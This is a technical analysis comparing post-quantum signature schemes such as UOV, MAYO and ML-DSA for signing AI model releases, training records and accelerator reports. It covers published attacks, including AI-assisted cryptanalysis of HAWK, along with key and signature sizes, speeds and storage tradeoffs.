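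QR-UOV has the best record of the three. Its field has an odd number of elements, 127, so Ran's original attack doesn't apply. In January, Orihara (2026), in *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT*, reported the QR-UOV team's analysis of Just Guess, a new forgery algorithm. Its complexity against the main category 1 parameter set would be 2²⁵⁶, compared with 2¹⁵⁸ for a previously known algorithm.

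Many of the researchers who attack these schemes, including Furue, Ikematsu and Ding, also design competing ones. This gives them a reason to look hard for flaws, but it also gives others a reason to check their estimates.

### Claimed and estimated strength

NIST's benchmark for category 1 is 2¹⁴³ elementary operations, because there are 2¹²⁸ possible AES-128 keys and trying each one takes about 2¹⁵ operations. The benchmarks for categories 3 and 5 are 2²⁰⁷ and 2²⁷².

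UOV started with almost no security margin. Its designers calculated that one type of forgery against uov-Is would take 2¹⁴²·⁷ operations and rounded this up to 2¹⁴³. Saarinen (2024), in *Bit security of UOV 1.0 (and MAYO)*, then pointed out a simple shortcut that puts uov-Is a couple of bits short of its target. The table's figures for the other UOV sets come from Wiggers's *History*, the change log of a website that tracks the candidates. Wiggers recorded them before Furue and Ikematsu revised their paper in June, so the paper's current version may give slightly different figures.

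| Parameter set | Category and benchmark (bits) | Published estimate (bits) | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| uov-Ip | 1 (143) | about 128 | Furue and Ikematsu's attack, recorded by Wiggers |
| uov-Is | 1 (143) | a couple of bits below 143 | Saarinen |
| uov-III | 3 (207) | about 182 | Furue and Ikematsu's attack, recorded by Wiggers |
| uov-V | 5 (272) | about 223 | Furue and Ikematsu's attack, recorded by Wiggers |
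| MAYO2, second round | 1 (143) | 112 | Ran's attack, in the MAYO team's estimate |
| MAYO1 and MAYO2, third round | 1 (143) | 150 and 145 | MAYO team, direct forgery |
| MAYO3, third round | 3 (207) | 222 | MAYO team, direct forgery |
| MAYO5, third round | 5 (272) | 296 | MAYO team, direct forgery |
| QR-UOV, main sets | 1, 3 and 5 | 158, 217 and 285 | QR-UOV team, direct forgery |
| SNOVA (37, 17, 2), second round | 1 (143) | 103 | Ikematsu and Furue |
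| SNOVA (29, 6, 5), second round | 5 (272) | 181 | Le and colleagues |

The numbers are counts of different kinds of operation and mostly leave out memory use, so a gap of a few bits means little. Wiggers uses a threshold of 128 bits instead of 143 for category 1, and therefore marks uov-Ip with a warning although it falls about 15 bits short of NIST's benchmark.

All the figures represent far more computation than any computer can do. Even uov-Ip, at about 128 bits, is above the 112 bits that RSA-2048 offers against ordinary computers. It is more worrying that the shortfall grows with the size of the parameter set, from about 15 bits for uov-Ip to 25 for uov-III and 49 for uov-V, because a cautious signer would choose the largest set for a long-lived record. MAYO's third-round sets all meet their benchmarks, but the team chose them a few months ago with these attacks in mind, and they have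 had little independent analysis so far.

### HAWK and cryptanalysis by AI

Multivariate schemes have lost ground, and so has the lattice scheme HAWK. HAWK had a different foundation from ML-DSA, and many cryptographers saw it as the successor to FN-DSA, according to the slides of a talk, *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) credits HAWK to an international team that included researchers at Leiden and CWI.

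The attack appeared on 28 July 2026 in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). It exploits a hidden symmetry of HAWK's lattice. Mathematicians had already shown that such a symmetry would allow an attack if someone could find it efficiently, but nobody knew whether that was possible for HAWK. The attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key of the small HAWK-256 size from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, and Anthropic released working code. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its old strength, which would remove much of its appeal. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK the next day.

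The way Anthropic found the attack may matter more for other schemes than the attack itself. A group of AI agents running Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and checked it in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The person guiding them had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Human reviewers had examined HAWK for two years without noticing the symmetry. One agent rejected the key idea as infeasible before another showed that it worked.

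The AI-found forgeries against MAYO came within weeks. Also in August, *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026) described a system in which AI agents propose attacks in bulk and exact tests discard nearly all of them. Eight published constructions failed to meet their designers' claims. In every case, the flaw was in what the designers had built on top of a hard problem, and the problem itself was not broken. UOV's descendants have a similar history. This pattern suggests that such a system would find fewer flaws in plain UOV, which builds very little on top of its hard problem.

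MQOM, the MPC-in-the-head candidate, has also been attacked, even though it hides no oil subspace. *Full-Key Recovery and Forgery from One MQOM v2.1 Signature* (2026) describes an attack that recovers the secret key from a single ordinary signature. For the parameter sets it examines, the attack requires less computation than the benchmark for their category. The paper concludes that blocking the attack requires a change to the scheme's design, so MQOM is currently no safer than the multivariate candidates.

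AI also makes results harder to check. Claude took a week to find an improved attack on a shortened version of AES, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Ran's SNOVA estimates also needed a correction, so a surprising new figure for UOV deserves some months of checking before anybody abandons the scheme because of it.

### Whether to diversify or wait

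HAWK's withdrawal supports the case for using several signature families. The flaw in HAWK doesn't affect other lattice schemes, but four months later Anthropic's quantum algorithm attacked the mathematics behind ML-DSA. According to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026), the algorithm needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest ML-DSA parameter set. But the independent cryptographers who assessed it expect others to improve it.

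The same events are also a reason to wait. HAWK passed the same two rounds as every candidate still in NIST's process, so getting that far is weaker evidence of security than it seemed in June. Anthropic has begun to audit other schemes. If $100,000 is enough to expose a flaw that experts missed, a company can wait for others to spend that much auditing UOV and MAYO before it depends on either.

A scheme's age is also weaker evidence of its security. Supporters of Classic McEliece, an encryption scheme based on a 1978 design, have long cited its age as a reason to trust it. Ivezic (2026) reports in *Classic McEliece* that researchers now estimate the cost of recovering its key to be below the claimed security, and that Germany's information security agency, the BSI, advises against new deployments. No practical attack exists. The public-key cryptography in everyday use is also decades old,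 and Mozilla understands that classical attacks on at least one widely used system have advanced substantially, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026). UOV's 27-year history is still useful evidence, but mostly about what human experts can find.

A company signing model releases can wait to adopt UOV, since SLH-DSA already gives it a second signature family. The choice is harder for someone who needs thousands of short signatures. If they paired UOV with ML-DSA and chose the fallback sizes, neither a flaw like HAWK's nor the loss of a few more bits of security could make the records forgeable. But the pair would be no shorter than an ML-DSA signature alone, so they would lose the short signatures that are UOV's main attraction, unless each ML-DSA signature covered a whole batch of entries.

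### Claiming another company's signature

Unforgeability, the standard test for a signature scheme, assumes that the signer created the key honestly and that the attacker wants to sign something new. In a provenance dispute, a dishonest party may instead create a key designed to match an existing signature. Suppose a company's model becomes valuable, and a competitor constructs a new public key under which the company's signature also verifies, then claims to have signed the record. This is not forgery in the technical sense, because the signature and the record are both genuine. After an accident, the company might use the same method to shift the blame to another supposed signer.

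Cryptographers call the missing guarantees "beyond unforgeability features", or BUFF. One, exclusive ownership, means nobody can produce a second key that also verifies an existing signature. Another prevents a signer from preparing a key under which one signature is valid for two different documents. Without it, a developer could publish a signed manifest for one model and later use the same signature on a manifest for another.

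UOV-type schemes don't get these guarantees from their security proofs. Beullens and colleagues prove that MAYO resists forgery under an honestly made key, up to the limits described above. A MAYO verifier hashes the document and the salt but not the public key, so the hash doesn't tie a signature to its owner. In 2024, Aulbach, Düzlü and colleagues examined the multivariate candidates and several other families, and found only three schemes with all the BUFF properties without a digest attached to the signature. PROV was the only multivariate one, and NIST has since dropped it.

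HAWK was another of the three, and its designers cited the analysis when they claimed the BUFF properties. Dao (2026) refuted the claim in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*. HAWK's reference verifier barely checks whether a public key is valid, so an attacker can register a specially chosen one. A company should therefore treat even a published BUFF result for a young scheme as provisional.

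The general remedy is to hash the public key together with the document and attach the digest to the signature. A 32-byte digest would make a 96-byte uov-Is signature a third longer. For signed AI records, the company can avoid that growth by putting its name and a digest of its public key in the manifest before signing it. A competitor's key won't match that digest, provided the verifier checks it. In a training chain, the digest is needed only in the first entry, since every later entry depends on the one before. A timestamp also helps by showing that the company's key was in use before the competitor's key existed.

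### Secrets that leak from the signing device

An attacker who can get near the signing device may not need any of the attacks in the table. Pébereau (2023) showed that a single vector from the oil subspace is enough to recover an equivalent secret key, whatever field the scheme uses, so a device that leaks one such vector has in effect leaked its key.

In *Oil, Vinegar, and Sparks*, Campos, Hahn and colleagues (2026) recovered a UOV key by inducing a single electromagnetic fault in the device, and they discuss countermeasures. Fabio Campos is also on the MAYO team. The Regensburg thesis collects the published side-channel and fault attacks on UOV, determines which also apply to MAYO, QR-UOV and SNOVA, and measures the performance of several countermeasures.

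Most of MAYO's published software avoids memory accesses and branches that depend on the secret, which stops attacks based on running time but not attacks that disturb the hardware. Beullens and colleagues note that MAYO's 16-element field suits masking, a defence that splits each secret value into random shares so that no single measurement reveals it. This is one reason they keep that field, even though the wedge attack works better there than in odd-sized fields.

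A company that signs a few releases a year can keep the signing device in a safe and limit who can reach it. Training chains are much harder to protect because the trainer has the time and access to try fault attacks repeatedly. A successful attack would let the trainer rewrite the run's history under a signature that still verifies. An auditor who relies on such a chain should therefore require the key to be kept in tamper-resistant hardware that the trainer doesn't control, whichever signature algorithm the chain uses.

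## Where storage, speed and key distribution differ

A uov-Is signature is 25 times shorter than an ML-DSA-44 signature, but its public key is 51 times longer even when compressed. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many signatures a verifier checks with each key and how the key reaches the verifier. Speed matters less, because only SLH-DSA signs slowly enough to notice.

The relative speeds in the table come from Cloudflare's *ML-DSA will have to do*. Cloudflare engineers collected them in June 2026 and set ML-DSA-44 to 1. These speeds mix results from many machines, so the table adds measurements on named processors where they exist. The measurement for ML-DSA-44 is of its forerunner, Dilithium2, and comes from eBATS's *Measurements of public-key signature systems on one machine* (2026), part of a public benchmarking project. The measurement for SLH-DSA-128s is of SPHINCS+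 and comes from *Post-quantum signature schemes*.

| Parameter set | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Relative time to sign / verify | Measured time to sign / verify | Processor and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uov-Is | 66,576 compressed; 412,160 full | 96 | 0.3 / 2.4 | – | – |
| uov-Ip | 43,576 compressed; 278,432 full | 128 | 0.3 / 2 | 1.97 / 0.24 million cycles | Intel Skylake, Amagasa |
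| MAYO1, third round | 1,456 | 464 | – | 0.36 / 0.19 million cycles | Intel Skylake, Beullens and colleagues |
| MAYO2, third round | 2,928 | 239 | – | 0.18 / 0.09 million cycles | Intel Skylake, Beullens and colleagues |
| QR-UOV, main category 1 set | about 24,000 | 200 | 9.3 / 20 | 0.87 / 0.46 million cycles | Intel Skylake, Amagasa |
| SNOVA (24, 5, 4) | 1,016 | 248 | 1.2 / 1.7 | – | – |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 1 / 1 | 0.18 million cycles / – | Intel Golden Cove, eBATS |
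| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | 14,000 / 40 | 336 / 0.4 milliseconds | ARM, *Post-quantum signature schemes* |

The UOV, QR-UOV and SNOVA rows describe second-round versions, so the third-round sizes may differ. Cloudflare's speeds for MAYO predate its new parameter sets, so the MAYO speed cells are empty.

The speeds are good only for rough comparisons. Cloudflare took them from PQShield's *PQ Signatures zoo*, a website maintained by Wiggers, which advises readers to take them "with a significant grain of salt". Cloudflare lists QR-UOV verification as ten times slower than uov-Ip, but with Amagasa's newer software it takes only about twice as long as uov-Ip. On Cloudflare's list, SLH-DSA-128f, a faster-signing version of SLH-DSA, takes 720 times as long to sign as ML-DSA-44, while the ratio between their predecessors on eBATS's machine is about 244.

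The two signing figures for uov-Ip also differ because they are for signers who store the key differently. A signer who keeps the whole 237,896-byte secret key in memory signs in less than a third of ML-DSA-44's time. Amagasa's 1.97 million cycles are for a signer who stores only a 32-byte seed and rebuilds the key for each signature. Even this takes less than a millisecond at three billion cycles a second.

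### A one-terabyte checkpoint

Hashing a one-terabyte checkpoint at two gigabytes a second takes 500 seconds. Signing the manifest then takes less than about a millisecond with ML-DSA-44 or any of the multivariate schemes, and about a second or less with SLH-DSA-128s.

Size doesn't matter here either. A full uov-Is key of 412,160 bytes is 0.4 millionths of the file, and the full key for uov-V, the largest set, is about three millionths. If a million customers each downloaded the checkpoint with a uov-Is key, the keys would make up 412 gigabytes of a one-exabyte total. The developer can choose on security alone, which favours the finished standards.

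That freedom extends to schemes that would be impractical elsewhere. NIST's draft SLH-DSA parameter set for keys that sign at most about 16 million documents has signatures of 3,856 bytes, less than half the usual SLH-DSA minimum, but Cloudflare puts its signing time at seven million times that of ML-DSA-44. If ML-DSA-44 takes the 0.18 million cycles that eBATS measured, one signature would take about seven minutes on a single core. That is far too slow for a web server, but a developer who has just waited eight minutes for the hash could use it.

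Key and signature sizes start to matter when the signed file is small. A LoRA adapter, a set of small changes that customises a larger model, might take 10 megabytes. Shipping a full uov-Is key with it adds 4%, a compressed one adds 0.7%, and an ML-DSA-44 key and signature together add 0.04%. For a two-kilobyte statement about a dataset, the compressed UOV key is 33 times as long as the statement. If the reader already has the key, UOV adds only 96 bytes, while an ML-DSA-44 signature is longer than the statement.

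### How many signatures repay a large key

A full uov-Is key is 410,848 bytes longer than an ML-DSA-44 key, but each uov-Is signature is 2,324 bytes shorter. Dividing the extra key size by the saving per signature gives 176.8, so UOV takes less space from the 177th signature onwards, or from the 29th if the key is sent compressed.

| UOV set and key form | Compared with | Extra key bytes | Bytes saved per signature | UOV is smaller from |
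|---|---|---|---|---|
| uov-Is, full | ML-DSA-44 | 410,848 | 2,324 | 177 signatures |
| uov-Is, compressed | ML-DSA-44 | 65,264 | 2,324 | 29 signatures |
| uov-III, compressed | ML-DSA-65 | 187,280 | 3,109 | 61 signatures |
| uov-V, compressed | ML-DSA-87 | 444,400 | 4,367 | 102 signatures |

The fallback sets that Ding and colleagues offered in August leave these results unchanged.

Whether UOV's small signatures make up for its large public key depends on how many signatures each verifier receives under that key. A company may sign thousands of records, but a customer who downloads only three of them, along with the key, falls short of the 29 needed to offset even a compressed key. An auditor who receives every record from a training run passes 29 almost at once. At one release a month, a customer who kept every release would need nearly two and a half years to offset a compressed key and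 almost 15 years to offset a full one.

The comparison is also biased toward UOV, because ML-DSA-44 has a larger security margin. Cloudflare estimates that ML-DSA-44 has 160 bits of security and would like a UOV parameter set with a similar margin, to guard against better attacks. UOV keys grow with the cube of the security level, so going from 128 to 160 bits would roughly double both the compressed key size and the break-even point.

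MAYO2 takes less space than ML-DSA-44 from the first signature on, with a key and one signature totaling 3,167 bytes against 3,732. Its parameters can also be tuned to the number of signatures a key will make. Beullens and colleagues list other category 1 parameter sets that enlarge the oil subspace and combine fewer vectors in each signature, which makes the key longer and the signature shorter. The table shows which of five of these sets needs the least space.

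| Vectors in each signature | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Smallest of the five for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (MAYO1) | 1,456 | 464 | 1 to 6 signatures |
| 5 (MAYO2) | 2,928 | 239 | 7 to 68 |
| 3 | 7,177 | 177 | 69 to 157 |
| 2 | 13,966 | 134 | 158 to 964 |
| 1 | 49,635 | 97 | 965 or more |

With one vector, MAYO reduces to UOV, but its compressed key is a quarter smaller than that of uov-Is and its signature is only one byte longer. The key is smaller because of linear terms that the MAYO team added in the third round. These terms block a type of forgery that would otherwise force category 1 parameter sets to have at least 64 equations, so this set can use only 58.

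The designers have published speeds only for their main parameter sets. Other sets are easy to produce by changing numbers in the software, but few people have examined them.

### 100,000 chips that report every hour

Hardware reports are the hardest case for UOV because each chip has its own key. If 100,000 accelerators each sign a report every hour for 90 days, each chip produces 2,160 reports, for a total of 216 million.

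With uov-Is, the signatures take 20.7 gigabytes and the full keys 41.2, for a total of 62 gigabytes. With ML-DSA-44, the signatures take 522.7 gigabytes and the keys 0.13, for a total of 523. UOV takes less storage than ML-DSA-44 once each chip has signed for 177 hours, a little over a week. Compressed keys reduce the UOV total to 27 gigabytes and the break-even point to 29 hours. MAYO2 would need 52 gigabytes and SLH-DSA-128s 1.7 terabytes.

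If each chip reports only once, for example to show at the start of the run that it is genuine, the result reverses. UOV needs 41 gigabytes with full keys or 6.7 with compressed ones, while ML-DSA-44 needs 0.37. Nearly all the UOV data would be keys, each used to verify only one signature.

The owner of 100,000 accelerators will hardly notice 523 gigabytes, about half the size of the checkpoint in the earlier example. At a kilobyte each, the reports themselves would add 216 gigabytes, whichever signature scheme is used.

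At Amagasa's speed for uov-Ip, verifying all 216 million signatures would take one processor core just under five hours. By Cloudflare's figures, ML-DSA-44 would take about half that, and SLH-DSA-128s, at 0.4 milliseconds per signature, would take a day. An auditor with a few dozen cores could finish any of these jobs within an hour.

The difference in signature size is hard to avoid only on a slow connection. Suppose a facility sends out just a 32-byte digest and a signature for each report, over a link deliberately kept slow to prevent the theft of model weights. The link would have to carry about 545 kilobits a second with ML-DSA-44, but about 28 with uov-Is if the keys were delivered beforehand on a disk.

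### One signature over many reports

A hash tree removes most of the storage difference, because one signature can cover any number of reports. If each chip builds a tree over its 24 hourly reports and signs only the root, once a day, the number of signatures falls from 216 million to 9 million. ML-DSA-44 then needs less storage despite its longer signatures, at 22 gigabytes in total compared with 42 for uov-Is with full keys.

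A chip that batches digests daily must store up to 24 of them, or 768 bytes. The delay is a more serious problem, because a chip that fails at 11 p.m. loses most of that day's evidence.

Chaining the reports avoids the delay. Each chip signs every report immediately but includes the digest of its previous report, as Liu and Sharma's training record does for each step. The latest signature authenticates every earlier report from that chip. Once an auditor has checked the signatures as they arrived, the archive can delete all but the last one for each chip. This works only if the report format has room for the extra digest, and anyone checking a report from the middle of the run also needs the later reports in the chain.

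Storage falls most when a collecting server builds one tree over all 100,000 reports each hour and signs the root with its own key. The table gives the size of the signatures and keys the archive keeps in each case, excluding the reports and digests.

| Arrangement | Signatures kept | uov-Is, full keys | uov-Is, compressed keys | MAYO2 | ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every chip signs every report | 216 million | 62 GB | 27 GB | 52 GB | 523 GB |
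| Every chip signs one tree a day | 9 million | 42 GB | 7.5 GB | 2.4 GB | 22 GB |
| Archive keeps the last link of each chip's chain | 100,000 | 41 GB | 6.7 GB | 0.32 GB | 0.37 GB |
| Server signs one tree an hour | 2,160 | 0.62 MB | 0.27 MB | 0.52 MB | 5.2 MB |

In the last row, UOV is again far smaller because there is only one key, but the difference is just five megabytes. An auditor who doesn't trust the server also needs the chips' own signatures, so one of the other rows applies.

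A tree is more useful to an archive than to someone who receives a single report. In a tree of 100,000 reports, the proof that one report belongs consists of 17 digests, or 544 bytes, and must be sent with the signature on the root. Together they take 2,964 bytes with ML-DSA-44, which is more than a direct signature on the report, and 640 bytes with uov-Is, which is nearly seven times the length of a direct signature. UOV therefore keeps an advantage when reports are sent one at a time to verifiers who already have the key.

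The archive can store one digest per report, which takes 6.9 gigabytes under any scheme, and recompute the report's 17 digests from it. Storing all 17 for every report would take 118 gigabytes.

### Keys in certificates and keys held in advance

Each certificate in a chain contains its owner's public key and the issuer's signature. An NVIDIA GPU's chain has five certificates, but a verifier normally has the root already, so only four need to be sent. Their keys and signatures alone would take 14,928 bytes with ML-DSA-44 and 266,688 bytes with compressed uov-Is keys.

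Cloudflare suggests using UOV only for the root of a chain, which the verifier already has. In the GPU example, the root's signature on the next certificate would take 96 bytes instead of 2,420, and the other keys would still use ML-DSA-44. That saves 2,324 bytes, or about 16%, which is useful in a web connection but pointless for a report that a server checks once an hour.

Storing keys in advance is also limited by the space they take. Cloudflare estimates that a typical browser would need about eight megabytes for the UOV keys of the roots and certificate logs it trusts. With a thousand roots, it would need more than 66 megabytes, while the entire download for a current version of Firefox is about 90 megabytes. Programs that verify AI models have more room for keys. Compressed keys for a thousand model publishers would take about 67 megabytes, which is less than a single small model takes.

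Getting the right key to the verifier and replacing it later is harder. A new root is often cross-signed, meaning that an older root signs a certificate for it so that software that doesn't yet trust the new root can accept it. That certificate has to contain the new root's key, which Cloudflare considers impractical for UOV because the key is so large. A publisher that changes its UOV key every year also has to send every verifier another 66,576 bytes each time, and verifiers have to keep the old keys for as long as the old records matter. Fifteen years of keys would come to only about a megabyte per publisher.

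Keyless signing uses a new key for every signature, so the size of a public key can't be spread over many signatures. A million records would carry 67 gigabytes of keys and signatures with compressed uov-Is, 3.7 with ML-DSA-44 and 1.9 with MAYO1. SNOVA would need even less, and an April paper by Ding and colleagues proposes parameter sets with certificate sizes below one kilobyte. SNOVA's repeated redesigns make it the least attractive of the four for a record that has to last fifteen years, although it would be the obvious replacement for elliptic curves in Sigstore if size were the only concern.

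### The cost of a compressed key

A compressed key is smaller to send, but the verifier has to expand it before use. On Skylake, Beullens and colleagues measured 59,295 cycles to expand a MAYO2 key and 29,885 to check a signature with the expanded key, so expansion makes up about two thirds of the work. For MAYO1, which requires more work per signature, the share is about 40%.

An auditor can avoid most of this by sorting the reports by chip. The program then expands one key, checks that chip's 2,160 reports, and discards the expanded key before starting on the next chip. For MAYO2 this cuts the total work by almost two thirds. Keeping all 100,000 keys expanded would take almost 12 gigabytes of memory with MAYO2 and 41 with uov-Is, for no benefit.

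Expansion is fast only on processors with instructions for the AES cipher, which MAYO uses to generate the key from its seed. With those instructions switched off, Beullens and colleagues' portable software took 1.9 million cycles to expand a MAYO2 key instead of 58,000. Cheap chips often lack these instructions. The software can still use the fastest AES code available, even if its timing leaks information, because everything it generates is public.

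Compression also creates a small problem for archives. In December 2024, Schmieg pointed out in *Comments for round second on ramp candidate UOV* that expanding a UOV public key was a one-way step, and suggested a trivial change to make it reversible. Under the version Schmieg read, someone with only the expanded key can't recover the compressed one. If a company puts a digest of its compressed key in each manifest, so that nobody else can claim the signature, a court that finds only the expanded key in 2040 won't be able to match it to that digest. The company should archive the compressed key, which anyone can expand later, and say in the manifest which form it hashed.

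### Memory in security chips

A server can easily hold any of these keys, but the small chips that sign and check hardware reports have far less memory. Beullens and colleagues tested MAYO on a development board with 640 kilobytes of working memory, two megabytes of permanent storage and an Arm Cortex-M4, a common low-power processor.

A full uov-Is key would fill almost two thirds of the board's working memory. The full uov-III key, at 1.2 megabytes, fits only in permanent storage, and the full uov-V key, at 2.9 megabytes, is too large for either. The compressed keys all fit in permanent storage. A verifier using a compressed key can generate the rest of the key in pieces and discard each piece after use, but it has to repeat that work for every signature.

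MAYO has a similar problem despite its short keys, because they expand to 117 kilobytes for MAYO2 and 828 kilobytes for MAYO5. The designers give results on the board for MAYO1, MAYO2 and MAYO3 but not for MAYO5. Checking a MAYO2 signature from the compressed key takes 6.9 million cycles, including 5.2 million to expand the key. The whole check takes about 70 milliseconds on a 100 MHz chip. Signing from the compressed secret key takes about 100 milliseconds, which is fast enough for an hourly report.

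Chip makers face the same choice between memory and time when they add UOV signing. Open Quantum Safe lists the uov-Is secret key at 348,704 bytes expanded and 32 bytes compressed. Open Quantum Safe's *ML-DSA* lists the expanded ML-DSA-44 secret key at 2,560 bytes. A chip that signs with UOV must therefore store about a third of a megabyte of secret data or rebuild the expanded key for each signature.

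Dedicated circuits may help. *Lightweight Hardware Accelerator for the UOV Signature Scheme with Oil Space Blinding* (Krieger, Czuprynko and Sinha Roy, 2026) describes compact UOV hardware as underexplored and presents a design that blinds the secret oil subspace, using random values to make leaks from the chip less useful to an attacker. Chip designers can't yet be sure which UOV parameters NIST will finally approve, and a circuit built for the wrong ones is much harder to replace than software.
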